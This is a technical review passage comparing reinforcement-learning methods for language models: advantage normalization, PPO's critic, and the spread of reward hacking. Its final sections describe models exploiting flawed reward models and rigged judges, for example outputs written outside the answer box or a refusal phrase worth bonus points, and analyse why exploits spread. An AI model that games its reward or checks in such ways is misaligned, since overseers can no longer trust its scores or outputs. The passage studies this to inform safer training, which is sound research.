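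Prompt difficulty also explains some of the disagreement among the other studies. Ge and colleagues found that dividing by the group's standard deviation helped when unsolved prompts varied widely in difficulty, but not when most problems were already solved. Liu and colleagues found that dividing by the batch's standard deviation did harm when nearly all rewards had become equal. But difficulty does not explain why dividing by the group's standard deviation beat dividing by the batch's on grade-school problems in one study and did worse on similar problems in the other. The studies used different models, loss functions and learning rates, and the differences in score are often not much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

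Group size may also matter. Ge, Liu and Chu and their colleagues all compared divisors with eight responses per prompt. At that size, choosing group or batch division changes the relative weight of two mixed groups by a factor of at most 1.5. With 64 responses the factor could reach 4, but none of them compared divisors at that size. Chu and colleagues also varied the group size while always dividing by the group's standard deviation. Going from 8 to 16 responses raised the average score from 45.3 to 47.3, a larger gain than any change of divisor gave without the correction for unanimous groups.

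Most of this evidence comes from mathematics with bounded, verifiable rewards, so it is weak evidence about learned reward models, whose scores have no fixed range. Hu and colleagues ran one comparison with a learned reward model, in which REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark and GRPO scored 46.8. But REINFORCE++ sampled one response per prompt and GRPO sampled four, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the divisor. Removing the division improved chat responses in the DARLING experiments, but those experiments did not include a version that divided by the batch's standard deviation.

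For learned reward models, the choice therefore depends mainly on the arithmetic. Unlike removing the division, dividing by the batch's centred standard deviation makes the learning rate and the KL coefficient less dependent on the reward model's scale. It also keeps advantages smaller in groups with closely spaced scores than in groups with widely spaced ones, so it doesn't turn small scoring errors into full-sized advantages. However, it doesn't adapt the step size to each prompt, and one extreme score can shrink the advantages of every other prompt in the batch.

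## Does PPO's critic make training steadier?

PPO takes its baseline from a trained critic instead of from the other scores in the group, so an extreme score cannot shift the baselines of other responses in the same batch. A critic can also make the gradient less noisy, which has helped most in experiments with small batches. But the extreme score still affects the policy update, and because the critic is trained on the same scores, its later predictions move towards that score.

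### How an extreme score passes through the critic

PPO usually computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE). At token t, the critic's prediction V(s_t) estimates the final score from s_t, the text so far. GAE first calculates how much each new token changes the outlook, a quantity that can be read as a surprise:

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is the reward at that token. The reward model's score arrives only at the last token, where no further prediction follows, so the last surprise is the score minus the critic's final prediction. (Earlier tokens can carry a KL penalty, which these calculations omit, along with a discount factor that RLHF normally sets to 1.) The advantage of a token adds up its own surprise and all later ones:

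A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. A surprise at the last token reaches a token k steps earlier multiplied by λ^k.

In the earlier group of eight, the reward model scored the last response 11.7 instead of 1.7. If the critic predicts 1.3 at every token of that response, the tokens have the following advantages.

| Tokens before the end | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
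|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 10.4 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 10.4 |

With λ = 0.95, the error mostly affects the last few dozen tokens, because its weight 100 tokens earlier is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. With λ = 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the score minus V(s_t). Every token then gets an advantage of 10.4, the same as RLOO gave this response.

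If the critic's predictions are flat along every response, the fading at λ = 0.95 doesn't reduce the faulty response's share of the batch's gradient, because the surprises of correctly scored responses fade in the same way. λ then affects how the error is spread across tokens, but not its size relative to the rest of the batch.

The other seven responses keep their advantages because the critic made its predictions before training on this batch. RLOO would have lowered each of these advantages by 1.43, and GRPO would have almost erased the differences among them. PPO resembles ReMax with a faulty sample, both in leaving the other advantages unchanged and in not limiting the faulty response's advantage. Gradient-norm clipping can still shrink the contribution of every other response.

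The error also affects the critic when it trains on the batch. The critic minimizes the squared difference between its prediction and a target computed from the rewards, and the gradient with respect to the prediction is proportional to that difference. The correct score would have produced a difference of 0.4, but the wrong score produces one of 10.4, so the gradient is 26 times as large. Squared loss also leads the critic to predict the average target for similar responses, so if one in a hundred receives 10 points too many, the prediction settles about 0.1 too high.

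RLOO's baseline error is large but affects only one batch. The critic's error is usually smaller, but it lasts into later batches and can spread to other prompts because one network makes all the predictions. At λ = 1, this error adds noise without bias, as with other baselines, because V(s_t) depends only on the text before the token. At lower values of λ, the advantage also contains V(s_{t+1}), which depends on the token the policy has just chosen. This use of later predictions is called bootstrapping, and it means that an error in V(s_{t+1}) can push the policy in the wrong direction on average.

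A critic can also learn to predict an error that the reward model makes repeatedly. If a certain phrase always adds 10 undeserved points, a critic that has learned this raises its prediction by 10 as soon as the phrase appears. The phrase then gets a large advantage, as do the tokens just before it when λ = 0.95, while the end of the response gets an ordinary one. The critic therefore directs the update at the phrase more precisely, even though the extra points were a mistake.

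### PPO's usual safeguards

PPO implementations often limit extreme values before or after the critic is applied. The simplest method is reward clipping, which replaces any score outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. With a limit of 5, the score of 11.7 becomes 5, and the error shrinks from 10 points to 3.3. However, an answer that deserves 11.7 is also reduced to 5. Clipping doesn't require a critic, and Hu and colleagues list reward normalization and clipping among the implementation details of REINFORCE++, which has no critic.

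Value-loss clipping limits how far the critic's predictions move in one round of training. If V_old is the prediction before the round and R is the target, the critic minimizes

max( (V − R)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − R)² )

With ε = 0.2, V_old = 1.3 and R = 11.7, the gradient becomes zero once the prediction rises above 1.5. As with PPO's ratio clipping, the limit has no effect on the first gradient step, and one large step can overshoot it. The limit also slows the critic's response to correct scores. At 0.2 per round, a prediction would need about 50 rounds to rise from 1.3 to 11.7.

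The third common safeguard, whitening, standardizes the advantages of individual tokens across the batch. Suppose a batch has 1,024 responses of 200 tokens each, with flat predictions and final surprises that have a standard deviation of 1. If 10 is added to a score that would have caused no surprise, every token of that response gets an advantage of about 9.5 at λ = 1, as in the REINFORCE++ example. At λ = 0.95, the response's last token gets about 42, because most tokens in the batch then have advantages near zero, which makes the divisor small. Real predictions vary along a response, so actual numbers would differ, but whitening does not guarantee modest advantages.

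A comparison between PPO and a critic-free method therefore often tests more than the critic, such as λ, the safeguards and the tuning effort. Ahmadian and colleagues turned off ratio clipping and value-loss clipping together, and neither seems to have mattered much in their PPO runs.

### Early comparisons with preference reward models

The first tests of critic-free methods for RLHF used learned reward models. Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that ReMax matched or surpassed PPO while running about 1.6 times as fast. They suggested that ReMax might perform well because it is simpler to tune, since it removes four PPO settings, including λ and the critic's learning rate. If so, the result partly reflects how hard PPO is to tune. ReMax's best-known figure, a 94.78% win rate for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, came from a comparison with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that was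 not trained with PPO, so it is not evidence for or against using a critic.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained models on two datasets of human preferences. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH) contains conversations with an assistant. The policies were Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) and Llama (7 billion). Each reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as its policy, and all methods in a column of the table used the same reward model. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses to 1,000 test prompts with reference answers from the datasets. The table gives win rates in percent.

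| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. The paper also states that the "most basic" policy-gradient algorithm beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3%, a range that is easy to misread as the benefit of removing the critic. It refers to vanilla policy gradient, which still has a learned baseline for every partial response and is essentially PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping. (The win rates in the table put the lower end at 2.8 points.)

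In the table, moving from PPO to vanilla policy gradient keeps the learned baseline and gains 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. Replacing that baseline with a moving average and treating the whole response as one action adds only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0. Sampling four responses and comparing them adds another 5.8 to 8.8. The critic was therefore about as good a baseline as a simple average of past scores, and much of PPO's deficit probably came from bootstrapping. A separate experiment with Llama on HH supports this, since rewards rose with each increase in λ across the four values tested (0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1).

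PPO's result on HH with Llama is poor enough to raise doubts about its tuning. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO. The PPO model's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses, and the judge had to choose the more helpful answer. Scores for the PPO model's responses had the lowest variance, 2.3 compared with 3.1 for RLOO, but very short answers leave less room for scores to differ.

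These reward models had no fixed score range, so extreme scores were possible, but the comparison does not report individual scores. In a separate test, Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the reward, but they compared RLOO only with a method that fine-tunes on the best response, not with PPO.

### Comparisons with right-or-wrong rewards

Later comparisons mostly use verifiable rewards. When Hu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems with code, PPO came last, with an average accuracy of 21.85% over five benchmarks, compared with 22.58% for GRPO and 24.10% for the group-baseline version of REINFORCE++. The gap between PPO and GRPO is small, and PPO did better on one benchmark. REINFORCE++ beat PPO on all five, but almost half of its 2.25-point average lead came from AIME 2025.

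Hu and colleagues describe their method as PPO with λ set to 1 and the critic replaced by group centring and batch normalization. Because the method changes several things at once, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Their separate comparison using a preference reward model did not include PPO.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, set λ to 1 for PPO, which removes bootstrapping as an explanation. They trained two reasoning models on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. PPO again had the lowest average among the trained models:

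| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| ReMax | 46.74 | 57.09 |
| RLOO | 46.15 | 57.02 |
| GRPO | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO | 48.06 | 58.11 |

Plots of the critic's predictions suggest a reason. The predictions for correct and incorrect responses differed only near the end. In correct responses they then approached 1, so the last tokens got almost no advantage, while the thousands of tokens before them had roughly equal advantages. The critic therefore assigned credit mainly by position, not by how much each step contributed.

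SPPO keeps a critic, but the critic makes only one prediction per prompt, the probability that the policy will solve it. Every token gets the same advantage, the reward minus that probability. SPPO beat GRPO at both model sizes with one response per prompt instead of eight, and a 1.5-billion-parameter critic worked slightly better for the 7-billion-parameter policy than a 7-billion-parameter critic (58.56). A learned baseline can therefore work well even where PPO's token-by-token predictions do not. However, SPPO trains its critic with a loss for yes-or-no outcomes. A reward model's unbounded scores would need a different loss, and with squared loss, extreme scores would again have a large influence.

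### Batch size, horizon and λ

A critic's main benefit is lower noise, which should matter less as batches grow, but most comparisons use only one batch size. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) varied batch size, task length and the amount of bootstrapping over more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO started from the same policy, made the same number of updates and used the same loss, so the main difference was how they computed advantages.

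Most runs used small networks on two simulated control tasks, swinging up and balancing a pole (Pendulum) and making a jointed figure run (HalfCheetah). Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions, with a single reward at the end, and batches ranged from 4 to 65,536 episodes. For mathematics, Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,000 problems, with batches of 4 to 4,096 responses. For longer tasks, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to work in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, with batches of 128 to 2,048. They repeated each control run with five random seeds and each mathematics run with three, but ran each terminal setting only once.

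They adjusted λ to the length H of each response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

In a long response, a surprise at the last token shrinks to about e^(−1/α) of its size by the first token, which is 0.005% for α = 0.1, 14% for α = 0.5 and 51% for α = 1.5. An extreme score would therefore barely affect the start of a response with the heaviest bootstrapping (α = 0.1), but would keep about half its weight there with the lightest (α = 1.5).

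The table shows how GRPO compared with each version of PPO. "GRPO from 256" means that GRPO led at a batch size of 256 and every larger size tested. "Tie from 256" means that PPO no longer led at 256 or any larger size tested, and the two were level at the largest. A difference counted as a lead only if it exceeded twice its standard error.

| Task | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
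| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO ahead at largest size |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO ahead at largest size | PPO ahead at largest size |
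| Mathematics | GRPO from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | Not tested | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

GRPO caught up with PPO as batches grew, except in three HalfCheetah comparisons with light bootstrapping, where PPO still led at the largest batch size. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up when episodes were longer. In mathematics, the best PPO version led by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16, but at 4,096 it averaged 48.2% and GRPO averaged 48.1%. On terminal tasks, PPO's lead reached 5.9 points at a batch size of 512 and disappeared by 2,048.

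GRPO is weak at the smallest batch sizes partly because it gets no gradient from a group whose responses all earn the same reward. A mathematics batch of four contained two problems with two responses each. Two right-or-wrong rewards match at least half the time, so in at least a quarter of these batches both pairs matched and GRPO got no gradient. PPO's critic rarely predicts a reward exactly, so PPO can learn from almost every response.

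Wei and colleagues explain the crossovers with two properties of a gradient estimate. Its alignment c is the cosine of the angle between its average direction and the true gradient, so c = 1 means that it is right on average. Its noise scale ν is its variance divided by the squared length of its average. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

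In an invented example, PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 100 responses, PPO's expected cosine is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.45. With 4,000 responses, they are 0.79 and 0.95. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 430 responses because more samples reduce the noise but not PPO's bias from bootstrapping.

Measurements in HalfCheetah fit this account. From update 500 onwards, PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every checkpoint, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. This is the most direct evidence that a critic steadies the gradient, although it comes from small control networks and has exceptions. The benefit did not require bootstrapping. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size.

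In their language-model runs, Wei and colleagues gave the critics help that a critic in ordinary RLHF would lack. They trained the critics before reinforcement learning began and gave them information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution or the grading tests. In mathematics, withholding the hidden information changed average test accuracy by at most 0.3 points. They did not repeat this check on the terminal tasks.

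Whether the critic is worth using also depends on how much computing time it takes. On terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and a batch size of 128 reached about the same accuracy as GRPO with a batch size of 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO figure excludes the critic's initial training, which took about 50 GPU-hours and served all the PPO runs. Even if all 50 were counted toward one run, PPO would use less than half as many GPU-hours as GRPO. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO's accuracy with 18% to 29% less computing time.

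Wei and colleagues also used the control tasks to test GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation on continuous rewards, where that standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero. They compared groups by taking the ratio of the 95th percentile of standard deviation to the 5th. The ratio was about 3 in HalfCheetah and in the longest Pendulum task. In Pendulum with 25 actions, it rose from 22 to 657 during training, and with 5 actions it reached 300,000.

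Despite these ratios, the division noticeably lowered scores only in Pendulum with 25 actions. With 5 actions, the policy did equally well at every batch size, so giving too much weight to uninformative groups did no harm. In the other tasks, the groups' standard deviations were too similar for the division to matter much. The simulator computed the rewards, so a reward model's errors cannot explain the lower scores in the 25-action task. This result supports the narrower claim that the division can direct training towards starting points where little remains to be learned.

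For extreme scores, the study's main limitation is that every reward lay between 0 and 1. No score could be ten points from the rest of its group. The experiments therefore measure sampling noise and the assignment of credit to tokens, and they leave resistance to extreme scores untested. One of the paper's proofs indicates how much a wider range could matter. For REINFORCE without a baseline, it bounds the gradient's variance by

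C M² H

where M is the largest possible size of a reward, H is the length of the response and C limits the squared gradient at each token. Raising M from 1 to 10 makes the bound 100 times as large. This is a worst case, and it does not predict whether a critic or a group mean would cope better.

### Training on a noisy reward model

Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested faulty scores more closely in *VRPO*. They trained policies with PPO and GRPO from the same starting model, using an unreliable learned reward model. The policy and the reward model both started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on customer-service conversations. The reward model then learned from 36,000 labelled examples. GPT-4o held conversations with the trained policies and graded them on completing the task, addressing the details of the request and communicating well. The table gives the average of the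 three measures in percent. Its last column shows VRPO, a version of PPO with a modified critic.

| Training step | GRPO | PPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.87 | 85.87 | 85.87 |
| 50 | 83.63 | 88.17 | 88.13 |
| 100 | 48.10 | 81.40 | 88.07 |
| 150 | 39.10 | 52.40 | 85.33 |
| 200 | 36.27 | 48.07 | 83.77 |
| End | 36.17 | 40.13 | 83.80 |

PPO with an ordinary critic improved at first and collapsed later than GRPO, but almost as far. Responses grew sharply longer under both methods, and Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the decline to a reward model that favored length. That is a shared, repeated error that a critic can learn to predict, not a rare extreme score. They do not report the sizes of individual scores or add extreme ones. They also did not run RLOO or Dr. GRPO on this task, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of PPO's critic from the harm of GRPO's division.

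VRPO restricts how much information about the text can reach the critic's prediction, and adds losses that tie the critic's internal features to those of a language model. Zhu and colleagues argue that such a critic can correct wrong rewards. This requires bootstrapping (λ below 1), which replaces part of the score with the critic's predictions, so a critic that ignores a spurious feature can weaken that feature's influence. At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, and the full faulty score still determines the average update, however good the predictions are. VRPO could also be stable partly because it learns more slowly from the reward model, since the starting model was already good and no method improved it by more than 2.3 points.

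Zhu and colleagues did include Dr. GRPO in their mathematics experiments. They sampled five answers to each problem from a model and treated the most common one as correct, provided that at least three agreed, instead of using known solutions. Some labels were therefore wrong, so a correct answer could earn 0 and an incorrect one could earn 1. The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics and science benchmarks.

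| Method | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.37 | 30.78 | 34.64 |
| GRPO | 14.41 | 32.43 | 35.19 |
| PPO | 20.60 | 32.51 | 34.55 |
| Dr. GRPO | 23.65 | 32.19 | 36.59 |

With wrong labels, GRPO did much worse than PPO on the 7-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO, which also has no critic, beat PPO by 3 points on that model and by 2 on the 8-billion-parameter model. GRPO's poor result must therefore come at least partly from the two divisions that Dr. GRPO omits, by the group's standard deviation and by response length, rather than only from its lack of a critic.

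## Which methods are more prone to reward hacking?

All of these methods are prone to reward hacking, and which is most prone depends on how many extra points a model can earn by exploiting the flaw in the reward. When an exploit earns many points, GRPO reinforces it more slowly than RLOO does, but GRPO can give an exploit that earns a fraction of a point just as much weight as one that earns many. Few experiments compare the methods on the same exploitable reward, and those that do mostly measure how soon hacking starts.

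### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires the same starting policy and reward model for every method. Each reward model has its own flaws, and how soon a policy begins to exploit a flaw depends on how often the starting policy already produces text that triggers it. The comparison also needs a judge that was not used in training to rate the responses, because the training score rises whether the policy has improved or is exploiting a flaw.

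The judge should compare policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, not after equal numbers of steps. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, recounts Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 finding that as PPO moves a policy away from its starting point, true quality rises, peaks and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps climbing. A method that learns twice as fast can therefore look worse after 1,000 steps only because it is further along the same curve.

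### How an extreme score becomes a habit

If a phrase adds ten undeserved points to any response, and the policy uses it in one response in a thousand, a batch of 1,024 responses will contain about one with the phrase. GRPO and RLOO both give that response a large positive advantage, so the phrase becomes slightly more likely. Later batches then contain more responses with the phrase, and each one raises the phrase's probability further.

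The table shows a group of eight responses as more of them contain the phrase, assuming that all clean responses have the same score. The total push is the sum of the exploiting responses' advantages, divided by eight.

| Responses with the phrase | GRPO advantages, with / without phrase | RLOO advantages, with / without phrase | Total push, GRPO | Total push, RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 10 / −1.43 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
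| 2 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 8.57 / −2.86 | 0.43 | 2.14 |
| 4 | 1 / −1 | 5.71 / −5.71 | 0.50 | 2.86 |
| 7 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 1.43 / −10 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0 / none left | 0 / none left | 0 | 0 |

As more responses in a group use the exploiting phrase, the advantage of each one shrinks, but the total push toward the phrase grows until half the group uses it. If only one response in the group lacks the phrase, it gets an advantage of −2.65 under GRPO and −10 under RLOO, regardless of its quality.

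When all eight responses contain the phrase, the ten points raise every score and the group mean equally, so they cancel and the group gives no signal for or against the phrase. Once 99% of responses use it, this happens in 92% of groups, and only a KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls the policy back. A learned reward model will usually still score the eight responses slightly differently, and GRPO scales those differences up to the same size as in other groups. If using the phrase twice earns a little more than using it once, the policy learns to repeat it.

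The habit starts slowly and then spreads fast. In a simplified policy that only chooses between exploiting and not exploiting, with probability p of exploiting, RLOO's average update changes p in proportion to

Δ p² (1 − p)²

where Δ is the bonus. One factor p(1 − p) comes from how often a group contains both kinds of response, and the other from how strongly a softmax policy reacts to a push. Going from 0.1% to 1% takes nearly ten times as many steps as going from 1% to 10%, which in turn takes seven times as many as going from 10% to 50%. GRPO follows almost the same curve at low p, with √(G−1) in place of Δ. In a real model the phrase can spread faster, because learning it on one prompt also makes it more likely on others.

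Experiments with GRPO fit this pattern. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used a language-model judge rigged to accept any answer written outside the required box. Exploitation began to rise sharply at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers, less than 1% of the responses generated by then. An unseeded policy produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 responses, and exploitation never rose sharply. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) started with a much higher rate of wrongly accepted responses, about 39%. After only 320 sampled responses per run, the acceptance rate had risen from 69.5% to 99.4% and correctness had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%.

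A general formula explains why the habit stalls at both ends. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change in any trait of the responses equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each response's probability. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, this becomes

change in p = p (1 − p) (ω₁ − ω₀)

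where ω₁ and ω₀ are the average factors for responses with and without the trait. The change is zero when no response has the trait and when all do. The reward need not target the trait, either. Soubki and Tan's team trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint.

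Whether GRPO or RLOO reinforces an exploit more strongly depends on how many bonus points the exploit earns. If one response in a group of eight exploits a reward flaw and all eight would otherwise score the same, that response's advantage equals the bonus under RLOO but is 2.65 under GRPO, whatever the size of the bonus. At the same learning rate, RLOO reinforces an exploit worth ten points 3.8 times as strongly as GRPO does. For an exploit worth 0.05 points, GRPO's reinforcement is 53 times as strong as RLOO's. The Adam optimizer cancels only the part of this difference that is common to all prompts.

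### When a small KL divergence hides a large hack

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail to prevent reward hacking if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the response's true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, so very large values are rare but not negligible.

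Their theorem says that if scores under the starting policy are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean, some policy has an average score above any chosen number and a KL divergence below any chosen positive number. The proof constructs one. Pick a high threshold t, raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, and scale down the probability of everything else to make room. Each response above the threshold is worth at least t, so the average rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about

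(c/t) · log( 1/P(score > t) )

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty approaches zero as t increases. The table shows this for c = 10 and two invented distributions. The average score rises by about 15 points with the heavy tail and about 10 with the exponential one.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence if P(score > t) = 1/t³ | KL divergence if P(score > t) = e⁻ᵗ |
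|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

If the true utility V is light-tailed, meaning that its tail falls at least exponentially, average utility must return to its starting value as the KL divergence goes to zero. A policy can therefore have a very high average score and a very small KL divergence, but no more utility than the model it started from.

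This result holds whether or not the errors are independent of utility. Its reassuring counterpart assumes independence. If utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy's utility grows without limit as the developers relax the penalty. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice. They suggest this is why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw quality decline, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed light-tailed.

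Those tests covered two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses sampled from a Llama model were approximately normal, and results for random text were mostly consistent with light tails. The tests also included a search for token sequences that would get extreme scores from the larger model. The highest-scoring sequence was only 1.9 points above the average, and the Llama model would almost never write it. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 and add 13.35 units of KL divergence. The search covered a small part of possible text, so it does not rule out heavier tails elsewhere.

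The theorem also does not imply that training would find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to raise both the score and the KL divergence. One obstacle is that a policy-gradient method learns only from responses it has sampled, and with the heavy tail in the table, a score above 1,000 occurs once in a billion responses.

The choice of method matters here because the theorem is about the average score. RLOO and ReMax follow the gradient of that average without bias, so if a rare exploit's score becomes a hundred times as large, its advantage grows by about the same factor. GRPO caps the advantage at √(G−1), so an exploit can gain influence only by becoming more frequent, which increases the KL divergence. GRPO therefore does little to push the policy toward the trade that the proof describes.

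### Does GRPO's rising KL divergence show hacking?

Hu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about GRPO when they compared methods using a reward model trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs. They started from a Llama-3-8B model that already followed instructions and used 20,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The table gives scores on Arena-Hard, where another language model judges the responses.

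| Method | Responses per prompt | Arena-Hard score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| ReMax | 1, plus 1 greedy | 45.1 | 805 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

GRPO's training score and KL divergence both rose quickly. REINFORCE++ improved more steadily and stayed much closer to the starting model. Hu and colleagues infer that GRPO was "hacking" the reward model and that batch standardization avoided this.

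The judge's scores do not support that inference. If one policy had gained its points mainly by exploiting flaws in the reward and the other had not, the judge should have rated the first one lower, but GRPO and REINFORCE++ tied. If GRPO finished with a clearly higher training score, the tie would be mild evidence that the extra points did not improve quality. But Hu and colleagues show the training scores only as smoothed curves, and they do not compare judged quality at equal KL divergence. They link hacking to longer responses, but GRPO's responses were only 3% longer than those of REINFORCE++.

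A simpler explanation for the rise in KL divergence is that REINFORCE++ divides both the score and the KL penalty by the same number, whereas GRPO divides only the score. If the within-group standard deviation were 0.165, as Li, Tian and colleagues measured on a different reward model, GRPO's penalty would be about a sixth as strong relative to the score as REINFORCE++'s at the same coefficient. GRPO also sampled four responses per prompt, so if both methods went through the prompts once, it trained on four times as many responses.

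RLOO is a closer match for GRPO because it also sampled four responses per prompt. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide by the group's standard deviation, yet it scored 2.2 points lower than GRPO and wrote slightly longer responses. The two methods also placed the KL penalty differently, so the gap does not prove that the division helped, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the division caused hacking.

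*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) makes a similar inference from weaker evidence. GRPO's KL divergence rose from about 0.25 to 0.74 over 400 iterations, while PPO's stayed near 0.43, and the paper calls GRPO's rise "a textbook signature of reward over-optimisation". But only the PPO run had a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and a policy without one will usually drift further, whether it is learning something useful or exploiting a flaw in the reward.

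### Added noise and stronger KL penalties

Two experiments in *Back to Basics* seem to show that RLOO is robust to a faulty reward model. Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with RAFT, which samples several responses and fine-tunes the policy only on the highest-scoring one.

In the first experiment they added normally distributed noise to the reward model's output, with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5. The noise lowered the rewards both methods earned, and RAFT lost far more at the two higher levels because it depends on picking the right response. If one of two responses is better by one point and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 5, the worse response wins 44% of the time, and RAFT then trains on it with full weight. RLOO's advantages are just as noisy in a single group, but over many groups they average out to the true one-point difference.

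Zero-mean noise of this kind is hard to exploit because it doesn't consistently favor any type of response. Reward hacking requires an error that recurs whenever the policy repeats a behavior. The noise was also light-tailed, so errors of ten standard deviations practically never occurred. Ahmadian and colleagues did not include GRPO. With two responses per group, GRPO also keeps only the order of the scores, so it might lose some of RLOO's benefit.

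The second experiment varied the KL coefficient β, using Pythia models, the HH conversations and two responses per prompt. At β = 0.1, RLOO and RAFT ended at the same KL divergence, but RLOO had the higher reward. At 0.25, 0.5 and 1, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and drifted further from the reference model. However, these rewards came from the reward model used in training, and Ahmadian and colleagues say they did not study over-optimization, the decline in true quality as the training score rises.

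### Direct comparisons on exploitable rewards

Yao, Wang and colleagues compared GRPO and RLOO on a deliberately extreme reward in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen models that answer questions about images, in sizes of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. One exact refusal phrase earned 5 points, a response containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and anything else earned −1. Every response also lost half a point for each five words beyond the first 15. The best strategy was to answer every question with the 5-point phrase. A 235-billion-parameter model that was not used in training then judged whether each response was a hack.

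It classified 48% to 53% of responses as hacks after GRPO and 67% to 68% after RLOO. For DAPO, a GRPO variant that changes the clipping and the loss, the rate fell from 67.2% in the smallest model to 45.5% in the largest. Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower rate to its division by the group's standard deviation, which dilutes extreme rewards. The simplest case is consistent with this explanation. If one response in a group of eight contains the exact phrase and the others all score −1, that response's advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. However, a lone near-miss worth 1 point has an advantage of 2 under RLOO and the same 2.65 under GRPO. The length penalty can also outweigh the bonus, since a 115-word answer loses ten points.

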